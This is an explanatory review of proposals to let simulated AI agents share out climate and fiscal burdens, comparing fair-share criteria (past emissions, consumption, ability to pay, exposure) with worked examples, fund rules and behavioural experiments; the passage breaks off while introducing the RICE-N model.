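# Simulated AI decision-makers for political and economic allocation: proposals, criteria and objections

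## What it means to let simulated AI agents share out burdens and resources

Simulated allocation uses a computer model populated by AI agents to work out a possible allocation, or division, of a burden or a resource among countries or people. The burden is often the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and the resource may be tax revenue, a public fund or aid. Economists have long built models of this sort with hand-written rules of behaviour. In newer models, the simulated countries, citizens or tax authorities learn their own behaviour, or a large language model generates it. The models run in a sandbox, a closed setting whose decisions have no direct effect outside it. Researchers disagree about how much weight policymakers should give the results.

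### Four simulated countries bargain over emissions

A small example shows what goes on inside. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, put four simulated countries through the years 2016 to 2085. Each year has three steps. Every country first makes an offer to each of the others, promising a level of effort on methane and requesting a level in return (zero, half or full). Each then accepts or rejects the offers in front of it. Finally each picks its actual policy: how hard to work on clean energy, methane and land use, and whether to spend 0, 3 or 8% of output on protection against climate damage. Nothing forces a country to do what it promised. A climate model turns the four countries' joint emissions into a global temperature, the temperature determines each country's damage, and the year ends with a score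 for each country:

$$\text{score} \propto -(\text{climate damage} + \text{cost of policy} + \text{any fine for a broken promise})$$

An analyst can now see how much each country contributed. With medium climate damage and no fines, individual countries' shares of the total mitigation ranged from 13% to 46% over three runs, compared with 25% each under an even split. Warming peaked at 1.54 to 1.56°C above the 1900 level, against 1.51°C when all four countries made equal effort. The explanation is free-riding. When the researchers started from the equal-effort policy and lowered one country's effort, that country's score improved from −21.78 to −21.69, while the other three each fell to −21.87. A small fine narrowed the shares to between 19% and 33% and lowered peak warming to about 1.48°C or slightly less, although the countries still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. Under a heavy fine, they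 stopped accepting ambitious commitments.

Those shares are easy to overinterpret. The four countries are identical, with the same costs and damages, so nothing about the country that ends up with 46% of the work explains its larger share. In another training run, a different country might well do the most. The score also combines costs in the model's own units and is a poor guide to anyone's income.

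### What goes into such a model

Every model of this kind has an environment, meaning the rules that turn actions into consequences, and agents, which choose the actions. The output may be a warming path, a tax schedule or a table of shares. Each agent has an objective, usually a number to maximize. The objective deserves the closest look because the agents have no other basis for choosing between actions. A simulated country whose score counts only its own costs will tend to free-ride whenever doing so improves its score.

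In climate work the environment is usually an integrated assessment model, which links an economy to a climate so that output causes warming and warming reduces output. In an invented example, a world with one economy produces goods worth 100. Production releases carbon dioxide, the resulting warming destroys goods worth 4, and the world spends 1 on cutting emissions, which leaves 95. If it had spent 3 on cuts and damage had fallen to 1, it would have 96. Real models repeat this calculation year by year, with the damage arriving decades after the emissions. When there are several regions, each pays for its own cuts but all of them share the reduced damage, which creates the free-riding problem.

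The economist William Nordhaus published DICE, on which many of these models are based, in 1992. A regional version called RICE has 12 regions, and a later model based on it, RICE50+, has 57. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the US government has used DICE to calculate the social cost of carbon. Their model, JUSTICE, combines the economy from RICE50+ with a different climate model. In it, 12 regional agents each set an emission cut and a savings rate every year from 2015 to 2300.

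The agents in these models play two roles. A party agent stands for one country or person and pursues that party's interests, as the four bargaining countries do. A planner agent sets the rule or the shares for all the parties. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In each round it hands out money from a common pool to four players, who may keep it or put some back, and whatever they put back grows by 40%. Its objective is to maximise the total that the players keep over the whole game, so it does badly if the pool runs out.

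Many models contain both roles. A planner announces tax rates, the simulated workers decide how much to work, and the planner then revises the rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats *The AI Economist*, whose planner sets income tax, as the main example of this two-level design. Such models are hard to train because each side has to learn while the other's behaviour keeps changing. JUSTICE fits neither role neatly. Each of its twelve agents represents a region, but all receive the same reward, based on global temperature and global output, so none has an interest of its own. Biswas and colleagues list this as a limitation because real countries are likely to put themselves first.

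An agent's role does not determine how its behaviour is produced. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The four bargaining countries learned this way. A language-model agent instead uses a large language model, which receives a written description of a role and a situation and writes down a choice.

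Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, built a tax simulation out of such agents. Each of the 100 workers has a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers state how many hours they will work. At the start of each simulated tax year, the planner, another language model, changes the rates in seven income brackets by at most 20 percentage points. The planner still works by trial and error, but it does so using a record in its prompt of earlier tax rates and the welfare that followed. The underlying model does not change.

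The wording of that prompt matters a good deal. When told to explore new rates and to settle on what had worked, the planner reached 84.9% of the benchmark optimum. Without the second instruction, it reached 63.0%. Language models also bring in whatever their training text contained, including opinions about fairness, whereas a network trained from scratch on a reward does not. Besides paying taxes, language-model agents can bargain. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) has five of them negotiate over a regulation for fifteen turns, after which an authority decides whatever they have left open.

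### Ranking the outcomes

Once the runs are finished, someone has to say which result is better. A social welfare function does this by turning everyone's outcomes into one number. The planner of Karten and colleagues maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is worker $i$'s income before tax and $u_i$ is the worker's utility, a score that rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. Suppose one worker earns 20,000 and another 100,000. The same gain in utility then counts five times as much when it goes to the first. That factor of five is a moral judgement, and the modellers made it before any agent had acted.

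Keeping the goals separate postpones the decision about how to weigh them against each other. Three hypothetical climate policies show how this works. Policy A leads to 2.0°C of warming and an output of 95, policy B to 2.5°C and 100, and policy C to 2.6°C and 97. Nobody who wants less warming and more output should choose C, because B is better on both counts. A and B make up the Pareto set, the options that cannot be improved on one goal without loss on another. Choosing between them requires deciding how much output to give up for less warming. Biswas and colleagues trained their agents under 100 different weightings of temperature against output and found 22 policies that no other policy in the collection beat on both goals. They then studied three of these more closely: one that favours the climate, one that favours the economy, and a compromise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For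 Economics* describes the result as an approximation to the true Pareto set, which may contain policies that the search missed.

Neither of the two goals in that exercise measures how burdens or resources are distributed. A policy can be in the Pareto set for global temperature and global output while one region does nearly all the work. Researchers therefore often also report the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one holder has everything). The index is the average gap between all pairs of holdings, including each holding paired with itself, divided by twice the average holding. If two people have 10 and 90, the average gap is 40 and twice the average holding is 100, so the index is 0.4. In small groups the index cannot reach 1. If one of four people has everything, it is 0.75.

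A planner's objective can also include the Gini index. The AI Economist multiplies productivity by equality, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design*. If equality is measured as one minus the index, the two people with 10 and 90 have a total of 100 and a score of 60. A division of 30 and 60 has a smaller total, 90, but its index is only about 0.17, so it scores 75. This planner would therefore choose the second division, although a planner that maximised only the total would choose the first.

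The index's meaning also depends on which quantity it is applied to. Biswas and colleagues apply it to the emissions of their 12 regions, counting each region once regardless of population. A low value therefore means that regions emit similar amounts, but not necessarily that people do or that the costs fall evenly. By this measure, the compromise policy has the lowest average inequality of the three they highlight, while under the standard RICE50+ solution the index rises to around 0.5 by 2100.

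### Explore, recommend, decide

People can rely on a simulation to three degrees. It can explore the consequences of different choices, recommend an allocation that somebody else may adopt or reject, or decide the allocation, in which case its output takes effect.

Most published work is presented only as exploratory. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and disclaim "real policy evaluation". *TradeWar* (2026), in which language-model agents negotiate over trade, similarly states that its setting is "not intended for real-world policy recommendation". Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont (2026), by contrast, use a simulated negotiation to recommend policies in *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations*. An optimisation algorithm uses the parties' private preferences to generate whole packages of policy intended to leave some parties better off and none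 worse off.

An AI planner has decided allocations among real people, but on a very small scale. After training their planner on simulated players, Koster and colleagues let it run the game for 40 groups of four people. Its allocations took effect each round, and the players' bonus payments depended on how much they had kept.

Most disputes about machine allocation depend on how much authority the speaker imagines giving the machine. The objection that nobody elected it is serious if the system makes the decisions, but has little force if it only works out consequences for a parliament to debate. The complaint that simulated countries do not behave like governments applies even to systems used only for exploration, since unrealistic behaviour in the simulation produces misleading results.

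Authors do not always distinguish the degrees. Biswas and colleagues write in their abstract that JUSTICE "generates policy recommendations", but in their discussion they write that the study makes none. Karten and colleagues present their simulation as a place to try out fiscal policy "before analogous algorithms are released into the wild", which assumes that such algorithms will one day make real decisions.

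### How sealed a sandbox is

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the word "sandbox" for something larger than a simulation. Their "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, sometimes on behalf of people booking real hotel rooms. They ask whether such an economy was built deliberately or arose unplanned, and how permeable it is, meaning how far events inside it and in the outside world can affect each other. They warn that a collapse among AI agents, similar to the 2010 "flash crash" that researchers attribute to automated trading, could spread to the ordinary economy. But they also write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because what the agents earn must eventually buy something real.

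Simulations in which nothing real changes hands are mostly isolated from the outside world, but they still draw on data from it. Karten and colleagues base their workers' skills on the 2023 American Community Survey, and Koster and colleagues built their simulated players by imitating people who had played several hundred games. A person who reads the results and chooses what to do about them stands between the simulation and any real effects. This separation is nearly complete when a model is used only to explore possibilities, but it disappears when the model makes the decision.

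Recommending is the difficult case, because the seal between the simulation and real decisions can weaken even if nobody changes the software. Tomašev and colleagues observe that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is, and something similar seems true here. Once a table of national shares is public, a delegation that likes its share can quote it in negotiations, despite any disclaimer from the modellers.

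The four positions in this debate differ on how much influence simulated AI agents should have over real decisions. Some researchers would use simulation only to test agreements before governments sign them, as Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) do in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* with RICE-N, a model in which regions try out different negotiation rules. Others would have an AI design sharing rules and then put them to a vote. This approach resembles *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, which tested whether a trained planner could produce a rule that groups of people, playing for money, measurably preferred. A bolder proposal is to let the AI make the allocations itself, without human approval of each one. Opponents reject machine allocation altogether because they think an AI would lack legitimacy, the right to decide for others, even if all its allocations were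 good.

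## The criteria: past emissions, consumption, ability to pay and exposure to harm

A planner agent needs a standard for judging shares before its training starts, and human negotiators need one too. Climate policy debates have mostly been about four standards: a country's past emissions, its consumption, its ability to pay, and how badly climate change will hurt it. A fifth, equal shares per person, comes up mainly in disputes over the right to emit.

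Three hypothetical countries make the criteria easier to compare. Country A is rich and industrialised early, B is a large middle-income country that industrialised late, and C is poor.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 500 million | 100 million |
| Historical emissions (Gt) | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Territorial emissions (Gt a year) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Consumption-based emissions (Gt a year) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
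| Income per head | $50,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Exposure to harm (0 to 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In this section, a gigatonne (Gt) means a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Territorial emissions are those released inside a country's borders. Consumption-based emissions are those released anywhere in the world to make what a country's residents use.

Suppose the three countries split a $100bn bill for climate action in proportion to their shares of one of these quantities. Country A released 60 of the 100 Gt of recorded past emissions, so by that criterion it pays $60bn.

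| Criterion | A pays ($bn) | B pays ($bn) | C pays ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical emissions | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Territorial emissions | 24 | 71 | 5 |
| Consumption-based emissions | 31 | 62 | 7 |
| National income | 45 | 54 | 2 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) C's bill stays between $2bn and $7bn under every rule, so the choice of rule mostly affects how A and B split the rest. A pays least if only present territorial emissions count, and B pays least if past emissions count.

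### Past emissions

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that today's warming depends on total past emissions and very little on when they happened. This is the physical basis for applying the "polluter pays" principle to climate change, under which those who caused the damage pay for it. The philosopher Henry Shue defended a version of the principle in 1999, arguing that if one party has gained by imposing costs on others without their consent, the others can fairly demand that it carry extra burdens until it has given up the advantage. On this view, A owes something because it grew rich by releasing emissions into the atmosphere without paying for the damage, and left B and C with part of the consequences.

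Brazil proposed a formula for applying the principle during negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. The formula tied each industrialised country's target to how much it had contributed to the rise in temperature. According to *The Role of Historical Carbon Emissions in Climate Cooperation*, governments rejected the idea, but similar proposals have resurfaced ever since.

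Anyone who applies the principle has to pick a start year. Suppose A emitted 25 of its 60 Gt before 1990, B emitted 5 of its 35, and C emitted 1 of its 5. If the count starts in 1990, the totals are 35, 30 and 4 Gt, and the bills become $51bn, $43bn and $6bn. A pays about $9bn less than it would under the full count, and B pays nearly all of the difference.

The warming caused by past emissions also depends on the gas. Methane breaks down within decades, so methane emitted in 1900 has little effect on today's temperature, while carbon dioxide emitted then still contributes to warming. In *Calculating countries' fair shares for addressing climate change*, Ives (2025) therefore calculated each country's contribution to warming in degrees, gas by gas, from 1850 onwards, and concluded that short-lived and long-lived gases need separate treatment.

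People who burned coal in 1880 could hardly have known that they were warming the planet. *Climate Change Negotiations Under the Shadow of History* (Banuri, Nguyen and Sergenti, 2025) describes how a rich country can argue in its defence that it used the best technology of the time, was unaware of the effects, and owes its wealth to innovation, effort and strong institutions as well as to fossil fuels. Philosophers call such unawareness excusable ignorance. Shue replied that paying for damage differs from being punished for it. Punishing somebody for harm that nobody could foresee would be unfair, but most people would still expect the owner of a burst pipe to help pay for damage to the flat below. Those who find that too harsh can count emissions only from 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report, and A still pays the most in the example.

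Counting emissions from a later date doesn't fully answer another objection, that many of the people who produced them are dead and many of today's taxpayers in rich countries were not yet born. One reply is that a country continues over time and inherits its debts, as it does with government bonds. Another is the "beneficiary pays" principle, under which people owe something because they enjoy the wealth that the emissions created, whoever released them.

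In 2005 the political philosopher Simon Caney pointed out a difficulty with this principle. Without the industrial revolution, different people would have met and had different children, so hardly anyone now alive would exist. It is then hard to claim that industrialisation made A's present citizens better off than they would otherwise have been. A defender of the principle could drop that comparison and argue that what matters is holding the proceeds. Somebody who inherits a stolen painting, for example, should give it back even if their parents met because of the theft.

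Caney preferred to accept that the polluter-pays principle doesn't cover emissions by people who are dead or had a good excuse, and to assign the cost of those emissions to those who can afford it. In the example, these are the 31 Gt emitted before 1990. If the countries split $69bn of the bill by emissions since 1990 and the other $31bn by national income, A pays about $49bn, B $47bn and C $5bn. A and B pay nearly the same amount, although A's people are four times as rich.

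### Consumption, trade and rich individuals

When a factory in country B makes steel for a car that somebody drives in country A, territorial accounts put the emissions in B. The case for counting them in A is that the driver uses the steel and the purchase created the demand for it. Territorial accounts also let a country reduce its reported emissions by closing factories and importing the same goods.

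In the example, counting emissions by consumption instead of territory raises A's figure by 0.3 Gt a year and C's by 0.1 Gt, and lowers B's by 0.4 Gt. This cuts B's bill by almost $10bn. A takes on most of that amount, but C also pays $2bn more, so this criterion does not always favour the poor.

Researchers estimate consumption-based emissions from tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other industry. For one country's consumers the calculation is

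$$E = f\,(I - M)^{-1}\,y$$

where $y$ lists what they buy from each industry in the world, $M$ gives the inputs that each industry needs per dollar of output, and $f$ gives the emissions per dollar of output. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inverse adds up the whole supply chain: the steel in the car, the coal that went into the steel, the machinery that dug the coal. Ives used this method with a database that divides each economy into 26 sectors. Sectors that broad hide a lot. A buyer of unusually clean steel gets the average figure for the whole metals sector.

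One objection to consumption accounting is that B's steelmakers and workers earn the profits and wages, and only B's government can regulate the plant. Drivers in A have no say over B's power stations. The usual reply is to divide the responsibility. If the importer and exporter each take half of the traded emissions, A owes $27bn, B $67bn and C $6bn. An equal division is the simplest option, but Jakob and colleagues proposed in 2021 to divide trade-related emissions according to who gains economically from the trade.

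The European Union already charges for the emissions from producing some imports, such as steel and cement, through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. This policy differs from the moral argument above because consumption accounting would have the importing country bear the cost. The EU instead keeps the revenue, and foreign producers may have to lower their prices to absorb part of the charge. Many developing countries complained about such measures at the UN's annual climate conference in November 2026, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

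National totals of either kind also combine the emissions of people who live very differently. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the highest-emitting tenth of the world's population caused 48% of emissions in 2019 and the lowest-emitting half caused 12%, including emissions from their investments. Suppose a million of C's people emit 50 tonnes each. Together they emit 0.05 Gt, a sixth of C's consumption emissions, and a rule based on national totals spreads their share of the bill over the other 99 million. In 1993, Shue distinguished the "luxury emissions" of the rich from the "subsistence emissions" that poor people need to live.

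Charging individuals directly would be hard, because household surveys tend to miss the very rich and no international body can bill a person. But an analyst can calculate shares by counting individuals and still assign the bill to governments, as at least one fair-share calculator already does.

### Ability to pay

Shue also defended the principle that when people share a task, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. This principle doesn't depend on history. A dollar matters less to someone who has many. Economists express this idea with welfare weights, which make a gain or loss count for more when it falls on a poorer person.

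The simplest measure is national income. A's is $5,000bn, B's is $6,000bn and C's is $200bn, so B gets the largest bill. Each country then pays about 0.9% of its income, which comes to $446 per person in A, $107 in B and $18 in C. B's government might reasonably object to paying the most when its people earn a quarter as much as people in A.

An exemption for basic needs answers that objection, and it also changes which country pays the most. If the first $5,000 of each person's income is exempt and, for simplicity, everyone is assumed to earn the national average, A has $4,500bn left to count, B has $3,500bn and C has nothing. A then pays $56bn, B pays $44bn and C pays nothing.

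The main objection to the ability-to-pay principle is that income doesn't reflect conduct. A country that grew rich on hydropower pays as much as an equally rich one that burned coal, and a government that cleans up its economy gets no reduction. In later work, Caney made the principle sensitive to history, so that those who became rich through emissions or other injustice pay more than those who did not. He also wanted to spare the poor from paying for their own pollution. Diplomats had already settled on a compromise in the 1992 UN climate convention, which refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The phrase covers both fault and ability to pay but doesn't specify how much weight each should have.

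### Equal shares per person

The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued in 1991 that if nobody owns the atmosphere, there is little reason for one person to have a larger claim on it than another. Their argument remains influential in developing countries.

Suppose A, B and C agree to halve their joint emissions from 4.2 to 2.1 Gt a year. Dividing that equally among their 700 million people gives 3 tonnes each, so A may emit 0.3 Gt, B 1.5 and C 0.3. C currently emits only 0.2 and could sell the spare 0.1. Under "grandfathering", which allocates rights in proportion to present emissions, every country halves what it emits now, and the allowances are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.1. B gets the same either way because it has 71% of both the people and the emissions, so the dispute is between A and C.

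Few philosophers defend grandfathering as fair in itself. Its appeal is practical, because it requires less sudden change from the countries that have to agree. Critics of equal shares argue that people's needs differ, since heating a house in a cold country takes more energy and people without public transport have to drive. Equal shares could also reward population growth, though fixing the population figures at an agreed year removes that problem. Ives instead included projected future populations, so that people not yet born have a claim too.

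Equal rights to emit are different from equal shares of a bill. Splitting the $100bn equally would cost each person $143, which is 0.3% of the average income in A and 7% in C. Ives criticises earlier assessments for mixing questions about emission rights with questions about sharing costs in one calculation.

### Exposure to harm

Exposure to harm matters mostly when distributing money. The argument for using it is that help should go where the damage is, especially when the people harmed did little to cause it. For example, the three countries could divide a $100bn climate damage fund according to their exposure scores.

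| Rule | A gets ($bn) | B gets ($bn) | C gets ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | 13 | 27 | 60 |
| Exposure score times population | 6 | 65 | 29 |

The first rule, which counts by country, makes C the largest recipient, while the second, which counts by population, makes B the largest. The rules use the same scores and differ only in this unit. The first gives $600 to each person in C and $53 to each person in B. The second narrows the gap to $290 and $129, which matches the ratio of their scores.

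There are reasons to use each unit. If every victim matters equally, a flood that hits a million people in a populous country should attract as much help as one that hits a million people in a small country. But a single storm can wreck most of a small island's economy and leave no unaffected region to pay for rebuilding, whereas a large country usually has such a region.

One possible source for the score is the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which the UN General Assembly backed in 2024, mainly as a supplement to the income figures used to decide which countries get cheap finance. Half of the index measures exposure to economic, environmental and social shocks, and the other half measures lack of resilience to them. The index combines its components with a quadratic mean, which squares the scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. A country that scores 80 on one half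 and 20 on the other gets about 58, where an ordinary average would give 50. This gives more weight to a severe weakness in one area, which is a defensible choice by the designers. The index produces one score per country, and users decide whether to multiply it by population.

Critics of such indices can fairly complain that the ranking depends on which indicators the designers chose, and that data are often worst in the places that most need help. Donors who accept these criticisms tend to keep the score but set minimum and maximum shares for each recipient. This limits the damage from a bad score, but it also means that part of the allocation no longer depends on measured harm.

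### Fair-share calculators

Several groups have put criteria like these into software. In *A New Idea as COP30 Approaches*, the economist Hahnel recommends the Climate Equity Reference Project's online calculator. Users choose how ambitious global cuts should be, how to weigh responsibility against capability, and the year from which to count past emissions. The calculator counts rich people in poor countries towards their country's obligations but excludes people below a poverty line, wherever they live.

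Hahnel chose a 1.5°C pathway, equal weights and a 1990 start. With these settings, the latest US pledge fell short of the country's fair share by 16.1 tonnes per person, and the EU's fell short by 9.0. South Africa and Nigeria had each pledged 0.4 tonnes per person more than their fair share, while Egypt's pledge was 0.1 short. The gaps for rich countries are large partly because their fair shares exceed what they could cut at home at reasonable cost. To close the gaps, they would have to pay for cuts elsewhere.

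Hahnel, whose essay is a piece of advocacy, also writes that changing the weights rarely makes much difference, because countries that industrialised early tend to be rich now. I expect this to fail for a large late industrialiser such as B. In the three-country example, equal weights on past emissions and income give bills of $52bn, $44bn and $3bn, but B overtakes A as the largest payer once past emissions carry less than about 26% of the weight. Governments argue most about the shares of countries like B.

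Ives's dashboard leaves more of the choice to its users. It shows how polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability to pay would each divide the $100bn a year that rich countries promised in 2009. It uses two other principles, grandfathering and equality over time, to divide rights to emit and to cause warming. Ives faults other tools for presupposing a single moral truth. Users are supposed to go back and forth between a principle and its results, revising whichever seems less convincing, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

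Calculators of this type contain no agents. They show what a rule would imply for each country, but not whether any government would accept the result. Modellers hope that simulated party agents can help with that question. The four identical countries in the model by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues have no history and no differences in wealth, so most of the criteria above could not be stated in it.

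### Official rules

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations under international law. It found that a state that breaches these obligations may have to make reparation to those it has injured. It also found that science can establish each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present, which helps the polluter-pays side by contradicting the claim that nobody can measure responsibility. But the court did not set national shares or a start year, and advisory opinions are not binding. It also said that a country's status as "developed" or "developing" can change over time, which matters a good deal to countries in B's position.

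The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which governments set up to help developing countries with climate harm they could not prevent, has gone further towards a formula. Climate Funds Update (2026) describes a long fight during its design over who could apply. Developed countries wanted to concentrate on small island states and the least developed countries, while developing countries replied that all of them have vulnerable people. Their standard example was Pakistan's 2022 flood, which affected 33 million people. Here, the dispute over whether the unit should be the country or the person had consequences for who could receive money.

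The board compromised for the start-up phase. The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage's *Decisions of the Board* (2025) provide $250m in grants, normally $5m to $20m per project, and reserve at least 50% for small island states and the least developed countries. Under them, the board is also to avoid concentrating support in any one country, group or region. If the invented fund excludes A because it is rich, allocating by exposure score gives B $31bn and C $69bn. Allocating by score times population almost exactly reverses the shares, giving B $69bn and C $31bn. If C is a least developed country and B isn't, the 50% floor changes this second allocation to $50bn each.

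Other climate funds use blunter rules of this sort. According to Climate Funds Update, the Green Climate Fund aims to give half of its adaptation money to the least developed countries, small islands and African states, the Global Environment Facility guarantees every eligible country a minimum, and the Adaptation Fund caps what each country can receive. The loss and damage fund's long-term allocation system is supposed to consider needs and the scale of impacts relative to a country's capacity to respond, but the board does not expect to finish it before 2027. The fund's founding document notes that data may be limited for some countries and encourages the use of knowledge from Indigenous peoples and vulnerable communities.

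The fund has so little money that the order in which requests are processed could become a criterion, although nobody had argued for it. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* that the fund had 176 requests worth $2.8bn by the end of June 2026. The first four to be processed came from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti. In July the board declined to consider these four on their own, citing fairness to the other applicants, and a member from the Cook Islands warned of a drift towards "first come first serve". The board added $92m, bringing the total to $342m, enough for about 21 requests of average size. It also asked its staff for a "starter package" of projects that would test different approaches, which it is due to consider on 15–18 December.

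Countries pay into the fund voluntarily, so none of the criteria determines who pays or how much. In *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), Palmuu reports that developing countries and campaigners insisted at the same meeting that rich countries have a legal obligation to pay. Developed countries objected even to language "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging".

The wider negotiations have the same gap. Governments agreed in 2024 on a goal of $300bn a year in climate finance by 2035, largely from developed countries. *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026) reports that some developing countries used preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2026 to ask for "burden sharing agreements" that would make developed countries provide more. Developed countries pointed to the record $136.7bn they had raised in 2024. A dispute over seats on the Adaptation Fund's board raised the question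 of which countries count as developed, because some governments feared that a change of wording could move the richer developing countries into the group that pays.

COP31, the annual UN climate conference, ended in Antalya on 22 November without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) records that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance, and that a proposed $120bn target for adaptation funding remained undecided. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blame the failure on the EU's insistence on language about fossil fuels. Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026) lists equity and historical responsibility among the subjects on which governments had moved further apart.

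### Whether invoking the past helps cooperation

Some negotiators suspect that talk of historical guilt makes agreement harder. Banuri and colleagues tested this with 212 students at the University of East Anglia. The students first did a decoding task, which earned 1,000 tokens for those in the role of rich countries and 250 for those in the role of poor countries. Everyone could then decode more words for a bonus of two tokens a word for the rich and one for the poor. The students did not yet know that this extra work could do harm.

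The students then played ten rounds in changing groups of two rich and two poor players. If a group's average bonus was above the session average, the group faced a 90% chance of a disaster that would cost each member 200 tokens, a fifth of a rich player's starting sum and four-fifths of a poor player's. Members could lower the risk by paying into a common fund. A total of 100 tokens reduced it to roughly 70%, and it could never go below 10%. Members had two minutes to discuss contributions by anonymous chat. In only some sessions, the researchers explained that the earlier bonus work had triggered the threat.

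| Average result | Cause not revealed | Cause revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, all players (tokens) | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Contribution, poor players | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| Contribution, rich players | 96.1 | 122.2 |
| Chance of disaster | 43.5% | 41.5% |
| Expected earnings, poor players | 113 | 129 |
| Expected earnings, rich players | 817 | 795 |

Revealing the cause had no statistically significant effect on the average contribution, but the rich players' share of the total rose from about two-thirds to about three-quarters. The poor players still gave a larger part of their starting sum, 15% against 12% for the rich. A score for the tone of the chat, based on counts of positive and negative words, fell by 38%, and the players' "type" became the most common word.

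I find the fall in the poor players' contributions more convincing than the rise in the rich players'. The same people played repeatedly, so their choices were not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall remained significant at the 5% level, but the rise was significant only at the 10% level.

That experiment is relevant to the excuse of ignorance, since the players caused the problem themselves without knowing it. *The Role of Historical Carbon Emissions in Climate Cooperation* reports an experiment relevant to cases where the emitters have died. Two players led countries in a first generation and chose how much to produce. Higher production brought more wealth and much higher emissions. Two successors inherited the wealth and had to agree on how to divide the resulting clean-up cost. If they failed, they faced a high risk of losing everything.

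Successors who didn't know where their wealth came from tended to split the cost evenly. Those who did know were more likely to split it in proportion to their predecessors' emissions, and they reached agreement just as often. Successors of high emitters offered to pay more, although they had emitted nothing themselves. They may have done this to avoid rejection rather than out of generosity, since the other side often rejected low offers and a rejected offer could lead to disaster for both.

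An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In a 2018 study reviewed by Banuri and colleagues, Kline and colleagues let three players in each group of six harvest wealth for ten rounds, while the other three could harvest only in the last five. Everyone knew that harvesting would make a later disaster more expensive to prevent. The early starters held back a little, taking 65% of what they could in the opening rounds, compared with 78% in a version where everybody started together. The latecomers then took 85% of what they could. These groups had more trouble averting disaster than comparison groups in which the researchers had assigned the inequality at random, and many latecomers said afterwards that they had contributed less because the set-up was unfair.

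The most likely explanation for the difference seems to be that Kline's players could not talk to each other and had to reach an all-or-nothing target. A poor player who contributes less in protest can make the group miss the target if the rich players have no chance to promise more. The sides could bargain in the two experiments where history did not harm cooperation. Tavoni and colleagues also found in 2011 that communication partly offset the harm inequality did to cooperation. But the studies differ in several other ways, and nobody has yet varied communication alone while holding the history fixed.

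Exposure may be the more troublesome criterion in practice. In a 2013 experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, which Banuri and colleagues also describe, rich players contributed less when the poor faced the greater risk, and groups often missed their target. In the other experiments, rich and poor players faced the same chance of disaster. Rich countries are more like Burton-Chellew's rich players, and unlike the students in any of these experiments, they can also leave the talks.

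## The case for testing climate agreements on simulated countries

Governments cannot try out a climate treaty before they sign it. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, it took effect in 2005, and its first round of targets ran to the end of 2012. By then the United States had declined to ratify it and Canada had withdrawn. Nobody can rerun those fifteen years with stiffer penalties, or with none, to see how much the treaty's design contributed to these problems.

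The most cautious supporters of simulated allocation would test draft climate agreements on simulated countries that can bargain, refuse and, where the software allows it, cheat. They would then change a clause and run the simulation again. Governments would see the results and still make every decision themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that such trials fill a gap, because many climate projections assume that countries will follow a prescribed plan and do not fully explore whether self-interested governments would. Policymakers are also used to evidence of this kind. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) note in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* that policymakers have increasingly used simulations in recent decades, including integrated assessment models.

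A trial can be useful even if the simulated countries are crude. Suppose a draft agreement lets each country set its own target and fines those that miss it. An agent trained to maximise its own score will probably set a target of zero emissions cuts. Because the loophole is in the draft, a finance ministry could find it just as easily, even if the agent is otherwise little like a ministry. Finding no loopholes in a simulation is weaker evidence about a draft than finding one, since real governments can do many things that no modeller thought to include.

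### How RICE-N works

Much of this work builds on RICE-N, a simulation with 27 regions that do not correspond to actual countries. It covers a century in five-year steps and tracks the carbon in the air, the global temperature, the state of the negotiations, and each region's capital, technology, population and trade balance. Each region observes only part of this information.

After negotiating, each region chooses how much of its output to save, how far to cut its emissions, how much to import from every other region and what tariff to charge on those imports. Its output then depends on the temperature:

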